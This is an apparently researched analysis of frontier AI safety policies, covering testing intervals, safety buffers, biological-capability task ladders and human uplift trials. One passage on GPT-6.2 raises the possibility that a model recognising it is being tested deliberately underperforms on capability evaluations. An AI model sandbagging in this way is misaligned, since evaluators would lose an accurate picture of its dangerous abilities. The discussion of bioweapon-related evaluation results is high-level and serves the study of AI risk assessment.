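Anthropic itself conceded much of this, calling the measurement of effective compute an open research question and writing that it might replace the metric with another in a similar spirit. There is still a case for using effective compute to schedule tests, because a developer can follow a model's general performance during training and tell when the next test is due before seeing any dangerous result. Using it to promise that a particular weapon-related skill is a 6-fold increase in effective compute away is much harder to defend.

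### When progress speeds up

How long a 4-fold interval lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside commentary on the company's October 2024 policy, gives a growth rate of 35-fold a year. At that rate, a 4-fold rise takes 4.7 months, and the remaining factor of 1.5 takes about six weeks. Under the 2025 policy, testing would ideally take about a month, so it would just fit within those six weeks.

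If the pace of progress doubles and a developer keeps its old testing dates, models will grow 4 × 4 = 16-fold between tests instead of 4-fold. A model just below the trigger at one test would be at nearly 16 units by the next, past the level of concern at 6. Growth during testing would also rise from 1.5-fold to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25-fold, so the developer would need a buffer of 16 × 2.25 = 36-fold to get the protection that 6-fold used to give.

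Testing by compute holds up better when growth speeds up, because the interval stays at 4-fold and the tests come twice as often. But each test still takes as long as before, and the model now grows 2.25-fold in that time, so the buffer has to widen to 9-fold unless the developer pauses training or learns to test faster. Faster testing may reduce quality. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its calendar interval from three months to six because the shorter one had forced its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. If later improvements arrive at 1.5-fold a quarter, the longer interval raises the allowance for them from 1.5-fold to 2.25-fold. The change is worthwhile only if the more thorough tests reduce missed ability by more than that increase.

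### The dispute over a "yellow line"

Anthropic's 2023 policy described a 50% success rate on the autonomy tasks in two ways that could not both be literally true. The main text used it to define the dangerous level itself, but an appendix called it a conservative figure chosen to create the safety buffer, which would place it well below the dangerous level.

Anthropic's 2024 evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus called the figure a "yellow line". A critic thought this quietly turned a level that required Anthropic to respond into one that served only as a warning, and argued that the company should have formally amended its policy. The critic did not allege that any model had reached the line.

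In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a respondent from Anthropic's side said that "yellow line" was the company's ordinary name for a threshold translated into test scores, so the difference was only one of terminology. Anthropic had also replaced the five sample tasks with other tests it considered stronger, and the respondent conceded that the old policy could be read as requiring a formal update first. The critic later withdrew the accusation and accepted that the policy had been ambiguous.

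The complaint about a broken promise therefore fails by the critic's own account. The policy's ambiguity was still a defect, because two readers could disagree about whether a model that passed three tasks had reached the danger level or was still 6-fold below it.

### From figures to judgement

Google DeepMind's first framework (2024) also used a factor of six, but for the interval between tests. The company aimed to test its models after every 6-fold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, and promised only an "adequate" buffer. By the arithmetic above, a 6-fold interval with the same 1.5-fold allowance for testing needs a 9-fold buffer. Similarly, the South Korean company Naver plans to assess its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased 6-fold, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

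In February 2025 Google dropped its numerical interval between tests and committed to testing its most powerful models "regularly". It also introduced alert thresholds, which follow the same reasoning as Anthropic's buffer but don't specify a number. To set a threshold properly, Google has to judge how much a model's capabilities could improve before the next round of tests, so the threshold should change whenever the testing schedule or the pace of progress changes.

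The April 2026 version loosens the definition further by letting Google base an alert threshold on expert assessments and other information as well as test results. Google carries out a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for a later version only if the gain in ability could undermine the earlier case for calling the risk acceptable. The growth that the buffer must absorb therefore depends on Google's release schedule and its view of which gains matter. Google publishes no figure for the buffer, so outsiders cannot check whether it is adequate or whether it has shrunk.

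Google's tracked levels also lie below its critical levels, but Google uses them to manage lesser harms, not as buffers. Google DeepMind (2025) separately states that it applies safeguards as part of ordinary development, before models reach critical levels. If those safeguards are strong, a late alert is less dangerous.

Anthropic dropped its 6-fold buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer it should require. It kept the 4-fold interval, which became one of two triggers for a comprehensive assessment. The other was six months' worth of accumulated post-training improvements.

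The "sufficiently far" test replaced the buffer. To meet it under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group. The policy left room for these enhancements because a customer might fine-tune the model, or a thief might improve a stolen copy, in the months after testing. Staff also had to forecast informally how test results would change before the next round. If Anthropic could not show that the model was sufficiently far from the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

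In effect, this was a buffer stated as a probability. It covered missed ability and later improvements, for which the 6-fold figure had left no room. But the policy didn't put a number on "unlikely", and the qualification about surprising advances excluded the most dangerous cases. A result like the one for GPT-4 Turbo might well count as surprising. The policy also required no further testing of a model that fell short of both triggers, so a model 3.9 times as capable as the last one tested could go without a comprehensive assessment. One provision resembled the old arithmetic. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual 4-fold increase.

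Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite removed the "sufficiently far" test and replaced the 4-fold trigger with the less precise standard of "significantly". Anthropic now publishes an extra analysis between its regular Risk Reports when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

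| Policy | When the developer tests or reports | Size of the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4-fold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months | 6-fold effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Aim of every 6-fold rise, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | "Adequate" |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Every 4-fold rise, or 6 months of post-training improvements | "Sufficiently far away" |
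| Google, February 2025 | "Regularly" | Set through alert thresholds; no figure |
| Google, April 2026 | Before a new frontier model's first outside release, and after material gains | Set through alert thresholds; no figure |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Reports every 3–6 months, with extra analyses for significantly stronger models | None stated |

Part of the reason may be that Anthropic now has less need for a buffer. In 2023 the company promised to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, and the 6-fold buffer was meant to ensure it could stop in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the 2026 policy turned some of the old unilateral commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer makes the general promise to pause, though it still promises to delay development in some situations, for example if it has a clear lead in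 highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

### The European Union's safety margin

As companies were dropping their numerical safety margins, the European Union included a margin in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the Code set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must apply them with a safety margin. The margin must suit the risk and allow for uncertainty about the model, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code's examples include capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. Anthropic's 6-fold figure did not allow for safeguards failing, because it covered only capability.

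Other provisions, which METR quotes, bear on how wide the margin must be. Developers that define tiers of risk have to base them on capabilities and make them measurable, and at least one tier must lie above the current model. They must use state-of-the-art elicitation, which should reduce the missed ability that the margin has to absorb. They also run lighter tests at trigger points of their own choosing, such as amounts of time or training compute, and update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. (The Code separately asks for estimates of when models will reach the next tier.)

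The Code's closest equivalent to an alert threshold is a rule that a developer must take measures before going ahead if a risk is unacceptable or if the developer can reasonably foresee that it soon will be. The Code gives no figure for "soon" and no unit for the margin, so one signatory could defend a 6-fold buffer and another a 30-fold one, depending on how much each thinks its tests have missed.

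## Ladders of proxy tasks

A safety buffer is useful only if the developer can tell when a model has entered it. One way to tell is a *task ladder*, a set of proxy tasks ordered from easy to threshold-level. The hardest task a model passes indicates how close the model is to the threshold. The biological tests that Anthropic and OpenAI run before a release are rough task ladders.

### Building a ladder

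The evaluator first writes out the path to harm for one kind of actor, from the idea to the act. This path is long for biological and chemical weapons, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it offers only to vetted users, describes the work as "knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive, prone to failure". The evaluator then looks for the steps at which people with the actor's background fail today. A step that everyone already manages makes a poor rung, because a model that can do it brings nobody closer to causing harm. CSIS similarly says that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm.

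The evaluator needs a safe task for each of these bottlenecks. If people fail because they can't work out why a laboratory procedure went wrong, the evaluator can ask the model to troubleshoot ordinary procedures. If they can't predict how a change to a virus alters its behaviour, the evaluator can test the model on a virus that causes no disease. Anthropic does this with adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), which gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells. A defensive task can also replace an offensive one when both require the same expertise, so Anthropic had teams plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease.

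The evaluator then orders the tasks by how often people succeed at them, how long experts take, or when earlier models first passed them. On an orderly ladder, a model that passes one rung also passes every rung below it. If models often pass rung 5 but fail rung 3, the tasks measure different skills, and the highest rung passed has no clear meaning.

Each task also needs a cut-off score above which the evaluator counts it as passed. Anthropic's biological tests use several kinds: a fixed score, the average score of human experts, a percentile among human participants, and the score of simpler software. These are not interchangeable. A model that beats the average expert at answering questions may still be a poor guide for a beginner, and a model that beats simpler software may still be worse than most specialists. None of these cut-offs follows from the wording of a capability threshold,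 so someone has to argue for the connection between them or ask a panel of experts to judge it.

Finally, the evaluator uses the results to place the model on the ladder. Suppose a ladder has eight rungs, with rung 8 as close to the threshold as a safe task can get. A model that passes rungs 1 to 5 and fails the other three lies between rungs 5 and 6. But if such a model has a 10% chance of passing each of the three higher rungs by luck, it will pass at least one of them 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), and the evaluator will place it too high. Requiring a pass in two separate runs cuts this to about 3%, but it doesn't correct for weak elicitation.

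### The rungs an actor already has

In the ladder that CSIS describes, the rungs are the actor's own resources, such as money, materials, staff and a way to distribute the result, and the model adds to them. The harm becomes feasible at the gate, and the gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to bring about, not how many people it would hurt.

In an invented example, a path requires background knowledge, a design, materials, laboratory skill, a way to check the product and a means of delivery. A model passes the tests for knowledge, design and checking. With its help, a novice who starts with nothing still lacks materials, laboratory skill and a means of delivery. A university laboratory that lacked a design and a means of delivery now lacks only the means of delivery. A state programme that lacked only a design now has everything. The model's test results are the same in all three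 cases, but it reaches the threshold only for the state programme.

CSIS describes a case from August 2026 in which researchers used AI models specialised in genomes to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that kill bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of them and obtained 16 working viruses. A success rate of roughly 5% is valuable to a laboratory that can make and screen hundreds of designs, but useless to someone who can't make any.

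This is why a developer needs different tests for its lower and higher biological thresholds. Clear explanations of routine laboratory work could help a science graduate a great deal, but a team of recent PhDs already knows most of what they contain. A shortage of good new ideas may hold that team back, and a test of routine knowledge does not measure whether a model can supply them.

### Karnofsky's very hard tests

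In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed that developers concentrate on the top of the ladder and build very hard tests, chosen so that the danger would be implausible if a model failed them.

Failing a test shows that a model is not dangerous only if a dangerous model would have passed. An easy test meets this condition, but models soon pass it, after which it can't rule them out. A test harder than the harmful act doesn't meet the condition, because a dangerous model could fail it. The best test for ruling models out is therefore the hardest one that a dangerous model would still pass.

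Bayes' rule, which updates a probability using new evidence, shows the difference. In this invented example, the evaluator starts with a 20% probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

| Test | Chance of failing if the model is over the threshold | Chance of failing if it is under | Probability it is over, after a failure | Probability it is over, after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 10% | 2.4% | 22% |
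| Well pitched | 5% | 90% | 1.4% | 70% |
| Too hard | 60% | 99% | 13% | 91% |

A failure on the easy test would be reassuring, but it happens only 8% of the time, and a pass barely changes the evaluator's opinion. The well-pitched test is usually informative whether the model passes or fails. A failure on the test that is too hard is only weakly reassuring, though a pass would be strong evidence that the model has the capability.

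In practice nobody knows the figures in the second column, and hard tests are slow and expensive to run. The proposal is still useful because it prompts evaluators to ask, for any rung, how likely a model that could do the dangerous thing would be to fail the test.

### Anthropic's tests for CB-1 and CB-2

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. This judgement rests partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had assessed three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biological and chemical tests, and it did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The results for Mythos 5.1 therefore show the rungs and their cut-offs.

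| Threshold | Test | Mythos 5.1 | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Planning a complex virology project from start to finish (two tasks) | 0.81 and 0.87 | 0.80 |
| CB-1 | Virology Capabilities Test (VCT): virology questions that include images | 0.58 | 0.221, the average score of experts |
| CB-1 | Designing DNA fragments that suppliers' safety screening would miss | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | 10 of 10 by at least one method |
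| CB-2 | Predicting how unfamiliar RNA sequences behave, and designing better ones | Above the 75th percentile of people on both parts, and above the 90th on prediction | The 75th percentile of 57 people, then the best of them |
| CB-2 | Predicting which altered AAV shells will assemble | Above the cut-off | The score of ESM-2, a ready-made protein model |
| Both | Helping specialists develop a catastrophic scenario, which they rate from 0 to 4 for uplift | Biology: median of 2. Chemistry: two ratings comparable to a knowledgeable expert, one of 0 | None; 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's |

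On the CB-1 tests, the model cleared one virology task by a hundredth of a point, scored 2.6 times the expert average on the VCT, and fell far short on DNA screening. Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" CB-1 and that it was difficult to be fully confident. In the document's summary, however, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, though "with some uncertainty". The difference has little practical effect, because Anthropic applies the CB-1 safeguards in both cases. This caution protects the public, but it also removes a reason to measure how far the model is from the threshold. Anthropic says it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold once those safeguards are in place.

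Small differences on the VCT mean very little. When Anthropic recently updated the software it uses to run the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order.

The cut-off for DNA screening has a different problem, which is that it requires success on all ten pathogens when an attacker would not need all ten. A model that succeeded 90% of the time on each pathogen, independently, would have only a 35% chance of succeeding on all ten with a given method. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts the automatic grading, which can reject designs that might work and accept some that would not.

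Mythos 5.1 did much better on the automated CB-2 tests. The people in the RNA comparison came from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology and had two to three hours. The model had two hours of computing, and one of its eight prediction attempts beat the best human score. When Anthropic gave it 24 hours and eight graded reports by an older model, it improved on every measure.

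Anthropic nevertheless judged the model to be below CB-2. Anthropic regards the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient, so the decision depended on what people found when they worked with the model. They reported four weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. It accepted the user's framing of a problem and gave optimistic plans, which it revised only when challenged. It almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misreported the findings of the research it cited. It also stated guesses as firm figures and drew up plans that ignored limits on laboratory space and staff.

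All four make the model a poor replacement for a leading specialist. But a crop-protection exercise in the same assessment is some evidence against this. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against the imaginary disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The firm that ran the exercise concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario, and Anthropic agreed.

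Five teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if both specialist teams had finished ahead of all three generalist teams, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in ten. The scenario was also defensive and concerned plants, so it's unclear how well the results apply to weapons. Still, CB-2 concerns whether a team can do without a rare specialist, and this test came closest to measuring that directly.

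The four weaknesses may also be partly due to the testing. The reviewers generally used an earlier version of the model without its usual safety training, and Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version. Better tools and prompts reduced them, although the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. Anthropic doesn't quantify any of the four, so readers can't tell whether the next model is likely to be free of them.

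### OpenAI's tests for High and Critical

In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI adds a third set of biological tests, "additional informational assessments", to those for High and Critical. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's determination that Astra and its sibling model Sol meet the High threshold in biology. Mowshowitz reads the results as showing that scores fell slightly on the High tests and rose slightly overall on the Critical tests. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve the Critical label but is not confident of this.

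The slight fall may be noise, a small real loss of ability, or the result of the model holding back. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz worries about deliberate underperformance for that reason. A ladder does not guard against deliberate underperformance, because an evaluator takes a failed rung as evidence that the model is lower on the ladder.

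OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, lists eight biological tests. Some concern protocols, troubleshooting and general knowledge of biological risk. Others ask the model to predict how altered proteins and viruses will behave, and one of these covers the same subject as Anthropic's AAV test. The two companies' ladders are therefore similar, with practical laboratory knowledge on the lower rungs and biological prediction and design on the higher ones.

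Turner quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three exploratory tests of GPT-6.2, which are meant to measure abilities closer to Critical. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, using 21 results from seven academics. The results are unpublished, so the model cannot have memorised them. But the sample is small, so if each result counted as one right-or-wrong prediction, a score of two thirds would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and graders score accuracy and novelty separately. Sequitur's simulated laboratory involves several weeks of work, with no further guidance after the model starts.

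OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to get threat ideas from a version of the model without safeguards. They found it weak at combining known biology into anything new, much as Anthropic's reviewers had found with Mythos 5.1. The finding is more credible because separate teams reached similar conclusions about separate models. However, OpenAI had told the experts to use short, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge. The Critical threshold covers what a model could do for an expert, who would know how to press it for more. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how close the model could bring a beginner to a new threat than of how close it could bring an expert.

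SecureBio had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. Its results give an outside check on part of the ladder:

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | About 61% | Experts 21.6%; GPT-6 Astra roughly three points lower |
| VCT-v2, designed to resist shortcuts | About 61% | GPT-6 Astra roughly three points lower |
| Questions on human pathogens | Modest improvement | GPT-6 Astra |
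| Questions on molecular biology, and on highly specialised biology | Lower | GPT-6 Astra |
| Reproducing published biological AI tools from scientific papers | 77.9% to 106.6% across tasks | Above the published baseline in some cases |
| Evading DNA screening | 69.8% | GPT-6 Astra 72.8% |

The results for the last two tests come from a version of the model without biological safeguards. The scores on the question-and-answer tests exclude questions the model refused to answer, so they measure the model's knowledge rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

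SecureBio found mixed changes between GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor and no distinct step up in biological capability, which fits Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had already placed the model above High and below Critical, and this comparison does not show where in that range it lies. Capability could level off for several releases near the bottom of the range or near the top, and the comparison would look the same. SecureBio also compared the model with PhD-level experts, whose median it far exceeded across the question-and-answer tests, but a score of nearly three times the expert baseline does not show its position in the range either.

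### What goes wrong with the rungs

Evaluators expected saturation to become a problem. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written around the start of 2025, described how the industry relied on models being too incompetent to be dangerous. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, an OpenAI model scored 75% on the benchmark's task of correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI evaluations, predicted that within a year it would no longer work to argue that models are safe because they lack dangerous abilities. He was about right for OpenAI's High biological threshold, since the company applied the matching safeguards to ChatGPT agent later in 2025.

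A failed rung sets an upper limit on a model's capability, so a model that passes rung 5 and fails rung 6 lies between the two. If a model passes all eight rungs, the evaluator knows only that it is above rung 8. When rung 8 is below the threshold, the model could be just past rung 8, just under the threshold or far beyond both. The evaluator would need other evidence to show that it had crossed the threshold.

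When a model gets every question right, its score doesn't show how far its ability exceeds what the test requires. On a test of 100 equally difficult questions, a model that gets 99.3% of such questions right has about an even chance of a perfect score. A model whose odds of success on each question are 7.4 times as high gets 99.9% right and has a 91% chance of a perfect score. If both get everything right, the evaluator can't tell them apart from their scores, or distinguish either from a model many times stronger.

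A cut-off can also stop being informative before the test does. Models score near 60% on the VCT, which leaves enough room for improvement that the test can still distinguish between them. But models passed the expert average long ago, and no higher cut-off marks the approach to CB-2 or Critical. A rise from 60% to 80% would show that models had become better at virology questions, but not how much closer they were to either threshold.

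People tend to treat the rungs as evenly spaced, which causes a less obvious error when they aren't. Anthropic calls its AAV test the simplest version of a much more complex problem, which would involve predicting how a whole virus behaves. Passing the test might be most of the work of solving that problem or very little of it. If a developer's models had passed one rung every six months and one rung remained, a forecast that they would cross the threshold in six months would be right only if the last gap were as wide as the earlier ones. The ladder provides no evidence that it is.

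Passing eight tests that draw on the same knowledge provides less evidence than passing eight independent tests, because the related tests are likely to mislead in the same direction. If n tests are used as signs of danger and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their results is about as informative as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent tests. Eight tests are therefore equivalent to about 1.8 independent tests when the correlation is 0.5, and about 1.2 when it is 0.8.

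Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological tests overlap because SecureBio helped write all three automated CB-1 tests that Anthropic used and also ran the VCT on OpenAI's model. GPT-6.2 Astra and Mythos 5.1 both score far above experts on the VCT. Their agreement confirms the scores but adds little evidence that high scores mean danger. The overlap is only partial, since GPT-6.2 Astra improved on some of SecureBio's tests and declined on others. A new test of a different skill would therefore be more useful than another set of virology questions.

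The tests most obviously omit manual skill, since everything in the two tables of results takes place on a computer or on paper. In a study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used the internet alone. But a separate trial in a real laboratory found no significant effect on finishing a series of tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test that narrows this gap slightly. It has 100 routine tasks in which a model interprets raw laboratory data but does no physical work. Raw data include failed experiments, blurred images and conflicting observations, whereas many older tests use figures that scientists had selected for publication.

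How much this gap matters depends on the actor. Laboratory skill may be the hardest step for a novice, so a ladder that leaves it out will make the novice seem closer to success than they are. A well-funded team of PhDs already has that skill, so for CB-2 and the part of Critical that concerns experts, the gap is a weaker reason to think the threshold is further away than the ladder suggests. The gap matters again for the other part of Critical, in which the model runs the equipment itself. Sequitur's simulation is the test closest to that.

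Choosing a cut-off after seeing the result is the easiest fault to avoid. Mythos 5.1 passes both virology tasks with a cut-off of 0.80, but it would pass only one at 0.85 and neither at 0.90. An evaluator who already knows the scores can find a respectable argument for any of these cut-offs without intending to deceive.

Anthropic handled one such case carefully. Two new measures on the RNA task separated recent models better than the old measures did. Anthropic reported the new measures but kept its cut-offs on the old ones, for consistency with earlier assessments. This prevented a convenient change to the cut-offs, but it left the sharper measures without any link to a threshold. The threshold for Sequitur's simulation should have been set before the results were known, but the results came first. In a passage that Turner quotes, OpenAI says that it does "not yet have an indicative threshold"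 for concerning results, so whoever sets one can now look up how GPT-6.2 Astra performed before doing so.

Outsiders can look for this fault only if developers explain their tests, and in 2025 the explanations lacked detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several reports with STREAM, a list of 23 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a test with long written answers. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for at most 5 of 19 criteria on any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 for at most 11 of 23. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.1 does state a cut-off for every automated test, so readers can see that the margin on one pass was a hundredth of a point.

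## Measuring uplift in trials with people

A threshold such as Anthropic's CB-1 is about what people can do with a model's help, so testing the model alone is not enough. An uplift trial measures that help directly. Researchers recruit participants who resemble the people described in the threshold, randomly assign them to a group with the model or a control group without it, and give both groups the same task. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in results too large to be chance can be attributed to the model. The task still has to be a harmless substitute for making a weapon, and someone still has to decide how much help is significant.

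Anthropic gives two reasons for running such trials. A quiz score doesn't show whether knowledge is useful in practice, and it is fair to compare a model's help with the easiest alternative a would-be attacker has, which is the internet. Few developers had run such a trial by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six companies it covers.

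### Choices that decide the answer

Researchers have to decide who counts as a novice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) accepted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. For their biological scenario, Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone who had completed a life-science degree. A new biology graduate has the kind of background CB-1 describes, so either trial could miss help that only a graduate would know how to use.

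What the control group may use matters as much. Hong and colleagues blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results, and let participants read online forums but not post questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based problems. Novices with models did better than the control group on seven of the sets. On the eighth, a virus-design task, the researchers had handed participants the scientific paper that the task was based on, and the control group scored 58% against 53% for those with models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature, which is where a model would have helped. (They had also left out part of the instructions by accident, and some models refused to answer, so the paper may not be the whole explanation.)

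A time limit can make a model that only speeds up work seem to make people more capable. If the model halves the time a task takes and the trial stops at that point, people using the model succeed and the control group fails, though the control group would have finished later. Anthropic's 2025 planning trial lasted up to two days, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and Hong and colleagues ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A patient attacker might have months, which is far more time than any of these trials allowed.

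The model's safeguards should be off, as in other capability tests. Hong and colleagues used models without safety filters, and Anthropic removed the safeguards from its model. Zhang and colleagues left them on, but about 90% of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

A trial can also test whether a model helps people who start from nothing or people who already have a draft. Gupta and colleagues measured both. One group planned with the model from the outset, while another planned without it and then used it to revise the plan on a second day. In at least one domain, the two effects were statistically significant in opposite directions. The revision result is harder to interpret because no group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement could be partly due to the extra day.

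### Written plans and laboratory work

The largest effects come from written work. The protocol-writing study that CSIS cites is from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, which means producing live virus from its genetic material. A protocol counted as feasible if it scored at least 5 out of 10 on a rubric, and the institute checked some of the protocols in a laboratory. Access to AI multiplied the odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7, with a confidence interval (the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well) of 2.8 to 7.9.

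Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the institute's odds ratio of 4.7 as "almost five times more likely", but an odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the ratio of the probabilities. If 1% of the control group succeed, 4.7 times the odds means 4.5% succeed with the model, which is 4.5 times as many. If 10% of the control group succeed, 34% do with the model, or 3.4 times as many, and if half succeed, 82% do with the model, or 1.6 times as many. The institute didn't report the success rates, so readers can't tell which of these cases is closest. Zhang and colleagues reported both the odds ratio and the success rates. Their novices had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.4 times as high.

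Hong and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over to laboratory work. They gave 153 novices a fully equipped laboratory, no training except in safety and the use of AI, and a list of materials that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Participants with models were therefore 0.79 times as likely to succeed (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62).

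There were some signs that the models helped. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more participants reached the step with models than without, and those with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. On the cell-culture task as a whole, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. A determined attacker probably resembles these regular attenders more than the dropouts. But attendance came after random assignment, so the regular attenders in the two groups may differ in more than their access to models.

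The gap between performance on paper and in the laboratory came partly from the models, which often proposed wrong DNA sequences and reagents that a novice has no way to spot. It also came from the users, 40% of whom never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if much of the difficulty lies in seeing how a technique is done. The UK institute is more optimistic about models in the laboratory. In its internal studies, novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more did better. However, the institute gave no success rate for people without a model, and heavier users may have been more diligent. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success in cell culture.

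### From an effect to a distance

To turn a trial into a distance estimate, an evaluator has to choose the smallest effect, m, that would count as "significant" in the threshold's sense, preferably before seeing any results. If the whole confidence interval lies below m, the trial is rule-out evidence. If the whole interval lies above m, it is rule-in evidence, at least for the task that the trial used. If the interval contains m, the trial is inconclusive. Statistical significance means only that the interval excludes zero effect.

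In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic chose two uplift figures for judging its planning trial, based on its analysis of the threat. It judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk at acceptable levels, and that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. The group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had an uplift of 1.70 times. Every participant made errors that would have caused the plan to fail.

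So Opus 4 was below the lower line of 2.8, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule the threshold out and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. The uncertainty in the result supports that judgment. Anthropic reported both averages with a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points but didn't define the margin. If it is the spread between individual participants in groups of nine, a 95% interval for the uplift runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8 but not 5. If it is the standard error of each average, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 7.6, which includes both.

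| Study | Participants | Task | Effect of the model | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three laboratory tasks | 0.79 times the success rate | 0.24–2.62 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts; number not given | Written virus-recovery protocol | 4.7 times the odds | 2.8–7.9 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8–10 per group | Written acquisition plan | 2.53 times the score | Not given |

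These effects can't go on one scale because they compare success rates, odds and rubric scores, and a value of m that suits one has no clear meaning for the others. Anthropic calls written trials substantially weaker proxies for the real thing, but it used similar cutoffs for its written trial to be conservative.

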